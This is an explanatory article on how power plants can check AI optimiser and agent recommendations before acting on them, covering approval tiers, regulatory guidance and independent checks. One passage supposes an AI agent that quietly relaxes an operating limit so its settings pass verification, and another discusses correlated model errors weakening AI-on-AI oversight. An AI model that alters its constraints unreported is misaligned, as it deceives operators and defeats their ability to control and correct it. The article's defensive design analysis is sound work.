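# Checking AI recommendations before acting on them in power plant control

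## How a power plant is controlled and where AI advice comes in

A thermal power plant uses heat, usually from burning fuel, to spin a shaft that drives an electric generator. Automatic controllers make most of the small adjustments, and operators in a control room supervise them. Plants have used machine learning, software that finds patterns in past data, in this work for decades. Power Magazine's *Generative AI at the Edge* lists control tuning, alarms and scheduling among its uses. Newer tools, some built on language models, give operators advice in plain English, and a few systems carry out their own recommendations.

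A recommendation is a specific change to plant settings that an AI system proposes, such as raising the steam temperature by five degrees. Acting on a bad one can waste fuel, wear out metal early, breach an emissions permit or shut the plant down. Checking it first means testing it against evidence that does not come from the AI and leaving the decision to a person. The things to check depend on the plant's machinery and how its controls fit together.

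### Gas turbines, steam turbines and heat rate

A gas turbine works much like a jet engine. A compressor draws in air and pressurises it, injectors add fuel, and the mixture burns at more than 2,000°F. The hot gas then expands through rows of blades and turns a shaft, which drives both the compressor and the generator. According to the US Department of Energy's *How Gas Turbine Power Plants Work*, the gas can reach 2,300°F, but some critical metals in its path withstand only 1,500 to 1,700°F, so air from the compressor cools those parts. Hotter gas generally makes the turbine more efficient, so the most economical operating temperatures are close to those that damage it.

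In a steam turbine, high-pressure steam from a boiler pushes the blades. A condenser then turns the steam back into water, and pumps return it to the boiler. Many gas plants combine a gas turbine with a steam turbine, using the gas turbine's hot exhaust to make the steam. ASME's *Gas Power Plants Are Efficiency Giants* explains that this combined cycle gets more work out of each unit of fuel than a gas turbine alone.

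Instruments monitor all of this. *SPEEDTRONIC Mark VI Turbine Control System* (Barker and Cronin, 2000) describes the sensors that one General Electric turbine controller reads: thermocouples for temperature, magnetic pickups that measure shaft speed by sensing the teeth of a rotating wheel, ultraviolet detectors that confirm a flame, and vibration probes. Elsewhere in the plant, instruments measure pressures, the flows of fuel, air, steam and water, the electrical output in megawatts, and pollutants in the exhaust such as nitrogen oxides. An optimiser can observe the plant only through these measurements.

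The usual measure of how well a plant turns fuel into electricity is its heat rate, the fuel energy it uses per unit of electricity produced. Americans express it in British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour is equivalent to 3,412 Btu, so dividing 3,412 by the heat rate gives the efficiency, as in this example from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *What is the efficiency of different types of power plants?*:

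3,412 ÷ 7,500 = 0.45, or 45 percent

A plant with a heat rate of 10,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour is only 33 percent efficient. A lower heat rate is better, and Power Magazine notes that it depends on the plant's design, operating conditions and output. A 500-megawatt plant with a heat rate of 7,500 burns 3,750 million Btu an hour at full output, so cutting the heat rate by half a percent saves about 19 million Btu an hour. Much of the commercial interest in AI optimisers comes from hourly savings of this size.

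### The layers of control

The fastest layer is the protection system, which is separate equipment that shuts down, or "trips", the turbine when it crosses a hard limit, whatever the controls or operators do. Overspeed is the classic reason for a trip. If the generator suddenly loses its connection to the grid, nothing resists the shaft's rotation, and within seconds it can spin fast enough to throw blades. On the Mark VI, a trip closes the valves that admit fuel or steam. Barker and Cronin describe a Backup Protection Module with its own speed sensors and processors, wired to one side of the trip solenoids while the main controller is wired to the other. Either can trip the turbine, even if the network between them has failed.

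The next set of controllers automatically holds values such as temperature and pressure at their targets, called setpoints. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a control loop in which a sensor sends a measurement to the controller, the controller compares it with the setpoint, and an actuator such as a valve moves to close the gap. The cycle then repeats. The Mark VI runs most of its control software every 10, 20 or 40 milliseconds, depending on the application, which is far too fast for a person to follow. Loops can also be nested, with the output of one becoming the setpoint of the next.

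A supervisory layer above these loops works over seconds to minutes, choosing the setpoints and coordinating the boiler, the turbine and their auxiliaries. In most plants it is part of the distributed control system, the network of controllers and screens that runs the whole site. It also exchanges data with the grid's control centre, because the plant must match its output to demand. Some plants add predictive control, which uses a model of the process to plan several moves ahead, or an optimiser that searches for the cheapest settings.

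Operators are the slowest layer of control and have the widest view of the plant. They watch the screens, change setpoints, start and stop equipment, and take over when something unusual happens. They also know things that no instrument records, such as which valve sticks and what the last shift was worried about. NIST's guide divides work between people and machines in roughly this way. It assigns automatic controllers to tasks where people cannot react quickly or consistently enough, and human oversight to most processes that could become dangerous.

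### Where a recommendation enters

AI advice usually arrives between the supervisory layer and the operator. *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?*, from Emerson, one of the main suppliers of power plant controls, places AI in a layer alongside the control system and outside the control loop. Emerson is describing its own products, and other products give AI a more direct role in control.

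Suppose a boiler is holding its steam at 1,000°F and an optimiser calculates that 1,005°F would lower the heat rate. In advisory mode, the AI proposes and a person makes or approves every change. The path runs like this:

1. Sensors send their readings to the control system, which stores them in a database.
2. The AI reads the data, runs its model and displays the proposal, perhaps with the expected saving.
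3. The operator rejects it, or accepts it by entering the new setpoint or pressing a button that enters it.
4. The steam temperature controller cuts back the water spray that cools the steam, and the temperature rises.

In automatic mode, the AI changes settings itself, within fixed limits, without anyone approving each change, so the third step disappears. Engineers might allow it to move the setpoint anywhere between 990 and 1,005°F, by no more than two degrees at a time. The operator can see the setpoint move and switch the AI off, but by then the steam is already getting hotter. Vendors often call this "closed loop".

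The control layers below the setpoint are the same in both modes, and they offer only limited protection against a bad recommendation. A temperature controller holds a bad setpoint as accurately as a good one. The protection system responds only at hard limits, and much expensive damage happens within them. For example, a boiler can run slightly too hot for months without tripping anything, and its tubes can crack later as a result.

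An AI system can also change how the plant runs without changing a setpoint. According to Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), Honeywell's Experion Cognition can automatically replace a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. If a steam temperature controller uses that value and it is five degrees too low, the controller will heat the steam to five degrees above the setpoint, just as if someone had raised the setpoint without approval.

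### The kinds of AI in control rooms

Optimisers are the most direct source of recommendations. Engineers train a model on data from the plant or a detailed simulation until it predicts how heat rate, emissions and output respond to the settings. A search program then looks for better settings. *Emerging Technology*, from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, reports that some plants are deploying AI to tune process control and others are piloting it.

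AI advice appeals partly because it is fast. Researchers at Peter the Great St. Petersburg Polytechnic University simulated a heat-and-power plant with five turbine units in about 280,000 combinations of operating mode and equipment condition, then used the results to train fast approximate models. CNews' *В Политехе ускорили оптимизацию режимов работы ТЭЦ в 16 раз* (2026) reports that the system finds settings in about 15 seconds, while the full simulation and classical methods take several minutes. Because approximate models make errors, the researchers check each proposed solution with the full simulation. Plant staff receive the results as prompts.

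Fault predictors look for early signs of trouble, such as a bearing whose vibration is slowly increasing or a pump that needs more power than it did last month. They output warnings, but a warning often becomes a recommendation in practice, because the natural response to a suspect bearing is to reduce load or take the unit off line, and both waste money if the bearing is fine.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, explain alarms, search manuals and suggest responses. Honeywell (2026) launched one such product, Experion Operations Assistant, on March 19, 2026. It combines a site's historical data with live readings and uses language models to warn operators of developing problems. Honeywell says that in pilots the assistant predicted problems an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm would have sounded. The pilot customers it names, Chevron and TotalEnergies, are oil companies,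 so the figure may not apply to turbines. The announcement also doesn't include a rate of false warnings, so it is hard to judge how much an operator should trust any single prediction.

In July, Emerson (2026) announced a set of AI agents for power and water plants. One helps with steam turbine startup, which involves a long sequence of steps, each requiring certain conditions to be met. If the sequence stalls, the agent identifies the missing condition and recommends a fix. Emerson says this took seconds in one early deployment, compared with hours of searching by hand. It also says its agents act only with human approval.

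Some language models already propose detailed control moves. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), researchers connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to a laboratory rig and asked for help in taking it from idle to power. Using 31 simultaneous measurements, the model correctly attributed the lack of power to fully inserted control rods rather than an equipment fault. It advised moving the rods in steps of 5 percent and holding for 30 seconds after each step. The advice was sensible, but it covered only one scenario on a test rig.

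An AI assistant can give a fluent answer that is wrong. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, report on an assistant that GE Vernova, the turbine maker, deployed at two gas plants. An early prototype used an image-reading model to reconstruct the plant's control logic from 6,979 pages of printouts, but only about half of the connections it reported were real. An assistant relying on that reconstruction could persuasively blame the wrong valve for a trip. Fu and Gabriel settled on a design in which the language model interprets questions and explains answers, while conventional software retrieves the technical facts from authoritative sources. Honeywell has taken a related precaution with Experion Cognition. According to Control Global, experts at the plant verify the guidance for each situation before operators can see it.

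Few engineers have put a language model inside the control loop. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) describes the attempts so far as small feasibility demonstrations and notes that the model is not guaranteed to answer in time, keep the process stable, or keep it within its limits.

### How a recommendation can be wrong

**Bad input data.** Suppose the steam in the earlier example is really at 1,000°F but the thermocouple reads 992. An optimiser aiming for 1,000 will recommend raising the temperature by eight degrees, even though every step of its calculation is correct. Control Global notes that readings from sensors that freeze or drift can stay within the permitted range and set off no standard alarm. GPT-4o did flag faulty readings on the reactor rig, but the examples given, such as negative flow rates, were physically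 suspicious, whereas a thermocouple reading that is slightly low looks normal.

A trained model is reliable only for conditions like those in its training data. A record heatwave, a new fuel or a rebuilt turbine can take the plant outside those conditions, and the recommendation may still appear on the screen in the same format, with as many decimal places. Drift, the gradual loss of a model's accuracy as the plant or its conditions change, causes the same problem more slowly. Conventional control has this problem too. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) notes that ageing equipment, new sensors or changed operating conditions typically force engineers to model and tune a controller again. The St. Petersburg group recalibrates its simulation automatically to allow for wear, which should help as long as the measurements used for recalibration are sound.

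An optimiser can give bad advice because its objective is wrong. If it is told to minimise heat rate, it will tend to favour hotter steam, which is more efficient. Hotter steam also shortens pipe life, but the optimiser won't account for this unless someone includes the cost in its objective. Adding more goals helps, but somebody still has to decide how much fuel a year of boiler life is worth, and that figure may be out of date by the time the AI uses it.

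The AI may lack local knowledge. For example, a contractor may have put a temporary clamp on a steam line, and the shift supervisor may have agreed to keep the temperature down until the weekend. If that agreement exists only in a handwritten log, the AI cannot take it into account. The developers of these systems can also lack local knowledge. Fu and Gabriel's team had used hours of computing time on those printouts before the controls engineers told them that the original software could export the same logic in structured form.

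An intruder could tamper with the measurements the AI reads, the model itself, or the recommendation on its way to the screen. According to NIST's guide, ordinary network technology has replaced much of the isolated, proprietary equipment that control systems once ran on, which makes remote access easier and attacks more likely. Keeping the AI off the internet, as Honeywell does with Experion Cognition, closes one route, but updates and documents still have to be brought in from outside. Tampering is harder to spot than an accidental error because an attacker can choose a change that looks reasonable and stays within the limits.

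## Deciding which adjustments need checks and approval

An optimiser as fast as the one in St. Petersburg makes proposals too quickly for an operator to investigate them all and still run the plant. The plant therefore has to decide in advance which changes a person should check, using a written rule for each type of adjustment, such as a change to the steam temperature setpoint or to the amount of air in the boiler.

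A plant should decide which adjustments need checks and approval before it chooses an AI system. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on AI in nuclear plants, Bye (2026) argues that a plant should first define the areas in which a system may operate, then set requirements for each area according to its risk, and choose technology that meets them. A plant that buys the AI first will be tempted to set the boundaries to suit what it bought.

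### Four questions for each adjustment

The engineers writing the rule first need to know how bad a wrong change could be. They should judge this by the worst value the AI could enter, even if it usually proposes sensible ones. A wrong change might waste some fuel, breach an emissions permit, cause an unplanned shutdown, crack a rotor or injure someone. Risk analysts would normally also ask how likely each outcome is, but that is hard to estimate for a new AI system. Bye points out that AI developers may talk about answers that are correct 94 percent of the time, while nuclear process control calls for failure rates of around one in a million. A gas plant can tolerate more failures than a reactor can, but it will rarely have a long enough record to show how often its AI is wrong. The engineers should therefore give more weight to how bad the outcomes could be than to how likely they are.

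Limits can make the worst case milder. Bye calls this confinement and says engineers can test a controller for its intended use if its inputs and outputs are restricted. Suppose separate control software refuses any steam temperature setpoint outside 990 to 1,005°F. Even if the AI's model fails badly, the worst it can do with that setpoint is hold the steam at one end of the range. An adjustment that needs a person's approval over a wide range may therefore not need it over a narrow one.

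The next consideration is whether the effects of a change can be reversed. An operator can restore almost any setpoint in a second, but that doesn't always undo the effect on the plant. Extra air in a boiler wastes fuel only while it is flowing, but overheated tubes stay damaged after the temperature comes down. Many effects fall somewhere in between. Running slightly too hot uses up very little tube life in a few hours but can use up a lot over a few months. The rule for such adjustments needs a time limit, after which someone reviews the change.

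The operator needs enough time before a change to look at the evidence, and enough time afterwards to notice a mistake and undo it. If a recommendation is useful only when accepted within ten seconds, the operator ends up approving it without checking it.

*A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for AI agents that help run energy systems, matches the type of supervision to the speed of the task. It would keep agents out of the protection and control loops that act within milliseconds to seconds. For tasks that take seconds to minutes, a person sets a range of permitted behaviour and steps in when the agent leaves it. For tasks that take minutes to hours, the person approves the work at checkpoints, and for slower ones, such as the next day's plan, the person reviews every output. The framework also considers how irreversible an error would be and how much information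 from different parts of the system the decision needs. The point about information applies inside a plant too, so a person should be involved if the right answer depends on a temporary clamp or an agreement in a handwritten log, even when the change looks harmless.

Finally, engineers have to check, for each hazard, whether the protection system would prevent the harm if the AI were wrong. It usually would for overspeed, because the trip is separate from the controls, but it would not for slow overheating. Engineers also need to confirm that the AI cannot alter the trip's setting, its logic or the readings it uses. An AI that replaces a drifting sensor's value, as Honeywell's can, would weaken any trip that relied on the same value. Bye notes that where a separate conventional system guards against the consequences of an AI error, the claim that the plant is safe can be based on that system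 and not on the AI.

### Turning the answers into tiers

The least favourable answer should determine the tier. If the plant added up scores instead, having plenty of time could offset the risk of a cracked rotor. The table sorts five adjustments this way. The placements are illustrative, and any of them could change depending on the manufacturer's limits or the machine's condition.

| Tier | Who decides | What puts an adjustment here | Examples |
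|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The AI, within narrow limits | The worst permitted change wastes a little fuel, someone can undo it in minutes, and separate protection covers anything worse | Boiler oxygen level |
| Operator approval | The operator on shift | A wrong change could breach a permit, trip the unit or cause damage, but there is time to decide, and the operator or separate protection can stop lasting harm | Steam temperature; gas turbine fuel split |
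| Second approval | The operator and another qualified person | The damage would be lasting and expensive, no trip would prevent it, and the decision can wait | Faster steam turbine startup |
| Off limits | People only, through the plant's engineering change procedure | The setting is itself a safeguard, or a mistake could hurt someone before anyone could react | Overspeed trip setting |

**Boiler oxygen level.** Boilers need slightly more air than the fuel requires, and operators track the surplus as the percentage of oxygen left in the exhaust gas. Too much air carries heat up the chimney, while too little leaves carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel, which in extreme cases can collect and explode. Close to a proven value, though, a mistake does very little harm, and separate flame detectors cut off the fuel if the fire goes out. The plant might let the AI adjust oxygen between 2.8 and 3.3 percent,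 in steps of no more than 0.1 every ten minutes, but only above half load and only while the oxygen analysers give matching readings. Outside those conditions, control returns to the operator's setting.

Raising the steam temperature setpoint from 1,000 to 1,005°F needs the operator's approval. The operator has plenty of time to decide and can lower the temperature before tube damage adds up. A plant could instead let the AI adjust the setpoint between 990 and 1,005°F without approval for each change, but an engineer should first work out how much this would shorten tube life. Going above the boiler's design temperature should need a second approval.

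**Gas turbine fuel split.** Many low-emission gas turbines divide their fuel among several groups of nozzles. Shifting fuel away from the steadier pilot flame generally reduces nitrogen oxides, but it also makes combustion less stable, causing pressure pulsations that can quickly damage the combustor. The operator has time to review the proposal but may not be able to correct a mistake before damage occurs. One person's approval is therefore enough only if a separate system monitors the pulsations and automatically reduces load or trips the turbine when they become too strong. Otherwise, the change needs a second approval.

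**Faster steam turbine startup.** Hot steam heats the surface of a turbine's thick rotor before its core, and the temperature difference stresses the metal. A shorter warm-up saves fuel and gets power to the grid sooner, but each start that is too fast uses up some of the rotor's life, and the rotor may eventually crack. The overspeed trip doesn't respond to this stress. Crews usually plan a startup well ahead, so a turbine engineer has time to review the evidence independently, which is more useful than a second signature.

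Engineers often set the overspeed trip at about 110 percent of normal speed. An AI might have a plausible reason to propose raising it, such as a series of unnecessary trips. But raising it on bad advice would weaken the backstop that operators rely on if they accept bad advice about something else, such as fuel. The trip setting is therefore off limits to the AI, as are protection bypasses and the limits that confine the AI.

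A small plant may have nobody on the night shift who is qualified to give a second approval. It can have an on-call engineer review changes that need one, or leave them until morning. Letting the operator approve them alone would remove the safeguard on the shift with the fewest people to notice a mistake.

### The December 2025 joint guidance

The most direct official advice on this subject is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the guidance on December 3, 2025 with eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary and, according to its disclaimer, imposes no requirements.

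CISA and its partners advise plants to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, citing safety and delays in the AI's response. This is weaker than a ban, so it allows for the automatic tier. They are concerned that when an AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators know about it. Where an AI actively updates control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes in plant state to trigger human intervention. For the boiler, rising carbon monoxide on a separate analyser could suspend the AI's control of oxygen and alert the operator.

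They are less strict about systems that only make recommendations, and suggest putting the advice through the plant's existing change management process, which engineers use to review alterations. Sending every five-degree change through that process would probably cost more than the fuel saved. With a tier table, engineers review each type of adjustment once, and the people on shift handle the individual changes.

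CISA advises training staff to check an AI's output against other instruments, such as vibration or temperature sensors, or their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is invalid. An operator who hears a pump running normally has some evidence against an AI warning that it is failing. A plant should therefore decide which other reading the operator will check for each adjustment that needs approval. If no other reading is available, that is a reason to move the adjustment up a tier.

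Plants should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. The guidance contains no numbers, so each plant has to choose its own. A plant might switch off an optimiser when the measured heat rate has differed from the prediction by more than 1 percent for an hour. The threshold is useful only if the conventional controls still work and the operators still know how to use them, and CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills. CISA also recommends that vendor contracts specify when AI features can be switched off and give the operator control over them, which matters when the AI comes built into other equipment.

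CISA says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments, because AI can fabricate plausible but false answers. Bye similarly distinguishes language models, which can hallucinate, from conventional machine learning, which engineers can to some extent check for giving the same output from the same input. A tool like Emerson's startup agent can still be used to find the condition that is holding up a sequence. But people should decide whether the turbine can safely start without that condition, because that is a safety decision. A language model also shouldn't count as the second qualified person, however good its explanation is.

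### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself), disregard or override their output, and stop them. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a result. A high-risk AI that adjusted a turbine automatically could therefore comply if its operators could understand, override and stop it.

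In electricity supply, an AI system is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in managing or operating the supply. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes this as a narrow test. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarified the definition of a safety component. It is now a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

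Most heat-rate optimisers probably fall outside that definition, but the boundary is unclear. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples from draft guidelines, including a high-risk AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown. The guidelines exclude an AI that warns a grid control centre of possible outages, because the warning is only one precaution among several and merely adds to the operator's options. Both systems find anomalies and inform a human decision, so a vendor could argue about which description fits its product. The guidelines also exclude a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline, and the Commission notes that the existing safety systems there keep working independently. Separate protection therefore helps to keep an AI out of the high-risk class, and it also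 helps to keep an adjustment in a lower tier.

High-risk obligations, including Article 14, were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the category that includes electricity supply. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed and do not depend on technical standards being ready, and systems already on the market or in service by then come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An optimiser that a plant installs before that date could therefore run for years without having to meet Article 14. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that the explicit exclusion for performance optimisation applies only from August 2, 2028, so vendors may have to rely on the general definition for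 the first eight months.

AI that is a safety component of machinery is regulated differently. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products covered by separate sectoral rules, a group that now includes machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028.

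American nuclear plants face a much stricter rule. Under 10 CFR 50.54, *Conditions of licenses*, only licensed operators may manipulate a reactor's controls, and one must be at the controls whenever the reactor is operating. The regulations define controls as equipment that directly affects the reactor's power level or reactivity, which is roughly how fast its chain reaction is growing or dying away. Staff must have the knowledge and consent of the licensed operator at the controls before they operate other equipment that could affect power or reactivity. This probably includes some turbine adjustments, since drawing more steam can change a reactor's power.

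Advisory mode fits these rules easily, because a licensed person makes the decision and moves the control. Automatic mode is harder to judge. An AI can't hold an operator's licence, but reactors have long had conventional automatic controls, and section 50.54 doesn't mention AI.

Part 53, a newer, optional set of rules for reactors, is more explicit about automation. The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, as they stood in July 2026, keep the ban on unlicensed people manipulating the controls. They also let a reactor's output follow the grid's demand for power if a licensed operator, an automated control system, or an automatic protection system with more cautious settings than usual can immediately reject an unsafe request. The regulator therefore accepts, at least for this task, that an automated system can reject unsafe requests.

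Section 50.54 could change. On July 1, the NRC (2026), the US nuclear regulator, proposed a broad revision of its licensing and oversight rules. Power Magazine lists Part 50, which contains section 50.54, among the parts affected, but not Part 55, which covers operators' licences. A nuclear plant should check the current text of either rule before relying on it.

None of the nuclear rules apply to an ordinary gas or coal plant. In the United States, such a plant must meet its emissions permit and its obligations to the grid, whether a person or an AI chose the settings. CISA's guidance is voluntary, so it does not oblige the plant to have someone approve an AI's changes. In the European Union, Article 14 will apply only if the plant's AI is a safety component. Insurers and turbine manufacturers may add conditions by contract. For most optimisers, though, the plant's own rule determines whether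 a person approves a change.

### Approving actions or approving goals

Zhang and colleagues argue that giving permission one adjustment at a time, as in a tier table, no longer works when the AI is an agent. In energy systems, people authorise an action, such as an order, an operating step or a setting. An agent receives a goal and works out the actions itself. It chooses what to read, which tools to use and what problem to solve, and may choose differently next time. Each action may look acceptable to the person approving it, even though nobody has approved the reasoning that connects the actions.

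Suppose operators ask an agent to cut the heat rate by 1 percent while keeping nitrogen oxides and steam temperature within set limits, but no combination of settings can do all of this. A conventional optimiser would report failure. An agent might relax one of the limits and solve that easier problem instead. If the operators then check the proposed settings against the agent's version of the problem, the settings will pass because that version contains the relaxed limit. Nothing in the result will show that the agent changed a limit without authorisation.

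Zhang and colleagues propose that people authorise the goal and its boundaries in advance, including the kinds of problem the agent may set itself, the limits it may relax, the path the system may take to the result, and how much the agent may promise other parties. People would repeat the approval whenever the agent's memory or tools change, because it is then no longer the system they tested. For the highest levels of autonomy, Zhang and colleagues want regular drills in which staff switch the agent off and see whether they can take over in time.

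This argument has not yet been tested in the field. Zhang and colleagues present their failure modes as predictions and note that the few existing prototypes act only on simulators. They also have grid dispatch in mind, where an agent might negotiate with many outside companies. They claim that an agent is ineffective unless it has all seven of the functions they describe, from interpreting goals to remembering past cycles. That seems too strong for a plant, since Emerson's startup agent does far less and, by Emerson's account, still saves hours.

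Despite this objection, approving individual actions can still work in a power plant, because an agent can affect the turbine only through a finite number of setpoints, valves and switches, and a person or a fixed limit can stop a bad command at any of them. But the example of the relaxed limit shows that a rule covering only physical settings leaves a gap. The plant can close it by treating the agent's objective and constraints as settings too, and preventing the agent from changing them. An agent that can't find a solution must then report this and let a person decide which limit, if any, to relax. The plant's checks should also use a copy of the limits that the agent can't edit.

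Approving each action separately can also miss a series of acceptable changes that add up to an unacceptable one. The operator should therefore see the goal and the remaining steps along with each proposed action. For a longer job, such as a startup, the plant can require that whoever the table lists as approver for the most restricted step approve the whole plan first. If the plan includes a faster warm-up, the turbine engineer reviews all of it before the first valve opens. The operator still approves each step as it comes, because the plant's condition may have changed since the engineer's review.

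## What makes a check independent

A check of an AI recommendation is independent if it does not rely on the data, model or person that produced the recommendation. If the check shares any of these, the mistake that caused a bad recommendation can also let it pass the check. A review by an operator or a turbine engineer protects the plant only if it can find an error that the AI missed.

### Data, method and person

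**Shared data.** In the earlier example, a thermocouple reads 992°F instead of 1,000°F, so the optimiser recommends raising the temperature by eight degrees. The plant then runs a second model, bought from a different company, and it also recommends eight degrees. Both models took the 992 figure from the same database, which took it from the same thermocouple, so their agreement confirms only that the arithmetic was right.

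A second thermocouple would be a better check, but two instruments can be wrong for the same reason. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. The review found three neighbouring pressure transmitters with clogged tubing, five others that staff had calibrated incorrectly, and nine level transmitters whose measuring method didn't suit the application. Comparing two instruments from the same group could have shown matching but wrong readings.

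Software that replaces bad readings can cause the same problem. If it calculates a failed sensor's value from the neighbouring sensors, comparing that value with the neighbours is not an independent check.

Two models trained on the same data can make the same error, even if they use separate instruments. Suppose an optimiser proposes shifting a gas turbine's fuel away from the pilot flame on the hottest day of the year, and a second model, using separate instruments, predicts that combustion will stay stable. If engineers trained both models on data from the same two winters, both are extrapolating to hot weather and could easily be wrong in the same way.

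A simulation has a similar weakness if the AI was trained on its results, as in St. Petersburg. It can catch the AI's errors in approximating those results, but if the simulation overstates the efficiency of a worn turbine, the AI has learned the same error and the check won't catch it.

A plant might also ask one language model to check another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. In one dataset of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

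Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A plant therefore can't assume that upgrading both models will make them better at catching each other's errors.

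Adding more models doesn't make a check independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a test in which models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority vote often missed the right answer.

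Models from different developers also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three developers' models on 568 questions, using a scale on which 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. The average was 0.77, whereas human forecasters typically score between 0.1 and 0.3.

A second model can still catch some errors, but it can also miss many. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one AI model had written. Two separate reviews by that same model found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of these reviews with one by a leading model from another company raised this to 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from that model's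 ability and not from using two different models. A cheaper model from a third company was no better at reviewing than the original.

Having the second model work in a different form may also help. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tests this on formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program should do. When models wrote two specifications in different formal languages, the rate of shared errors fell from 25.2 to 21.9 percent on one set of tasks and from 10.1 to 5.7 percent on another.

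None of these experiments involved turbines, so a plant shouldn't use their percentages for its own AI. But they suggest that a second language model is a partial check at best. A different kind of method, such as an energy balance, is safer. An energy balance compares the fuel energy entering the plant with the electricity and waste heat leaving it. It doesn't depend on anything the AI learned in training, although bad readings can still make the result wrong.

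An AI optimiser and its validator can have no code or sensors in common and still share an error if the same person sets the limits for both. The validator is software, separate from the AI, that accepts or rejects a proposed change by fixed rules or simulation. Suppose an engineer sets the optimiser's maximum steam temperature for an older turbine using the manual for a newer one on the same site, then uses the same wrong manual to set the validator's limit. The validator then accepts a steam temperature that is too high for the older turbine. A second engineer should take the validator's limits from the original documents, without copying them from the AI's settings.

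Maintenance staff can also make separate instruments fail together. A technician who calibrates two thermocouples against the same faulty reference will make both wrong by the same amount. Hauge and colleagues attribute about 40 percent of common-cause failures in pressure transmitters to operation, maintenance and modification, though they had only a few cases. Having different people calibrate the two instruments on different days, with different reference equipment, makes a shared error less likely.

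### How much a shared fault matters

A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats two or more safeguards at once. Simple arithmetic with hypothetical figures shows why it matters so much.

Suppose 1 percent of an AI's recommendations are wrong and the plant uses two checks, either of which can stop a change. The first check misses 20 percent of the errors and the second misses 10 percent. If the two checks' misses are unrelated, the share of all recommendations that are wrong and still get through is:

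1% × 20% × 10% = 0.02%

Now suppose that a tenth of the errors come from a fault that defeats both checks, such as a bad thermocouple that the AI and both checks rely on. The checks perform as before on the remaining errors. For 100,000 recommendations, the two cases compare like this:

| | No shared fault | A tenth of errors defeat both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
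| Errors that defeat both checks through the shared fault | 0 | 100 |
| Other errors that the first check misses (20%) | 200 | 180 |
| Of those, errors that the second check also misses (10%) | 20 | 18 |
| Total that get through | 20 (0.02%) | 118 (about 0.12%) |

The shared fault lets about six times as many bad recommendations through, and it changes which improvements are worth making. Halving the number of errors that defeat both checks because of this fault would stop 49 more of the 118, while halving the number of other errors that the second check misses would stop only 9 more. Adding a third check that relied on the same thermocouple would still let at least 100 through.

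A tenth is plausible when the check relies on a similar instrument nearby. In reliability engineering, the beta factor is the fraction of a component's failures that are common-cause failures. For process transmitters, which measure things like pressure, temperature, level and flow, Hauge and colleagues suggest 15 percent, compared with 6 percent in an earlier handbook. Their figures for other safety equipment range from 11 to 20 percent. They conclude that earlier reliability predictions for backed-up safety systems may have been too optimistic.

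American nuclear plants report lower figures for some equipment. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* that when a motor-driven pump fails to start, the chance that the same cause has disabled exactly two pumps is about 1 percent. The estimate rises to about 3.5 percent when the cause is environmental, such as debris or abnormal temperatures. Common-cause failures of all kinds at these plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. A tenth would therefore be too pessimistic for some well-separated equipment.

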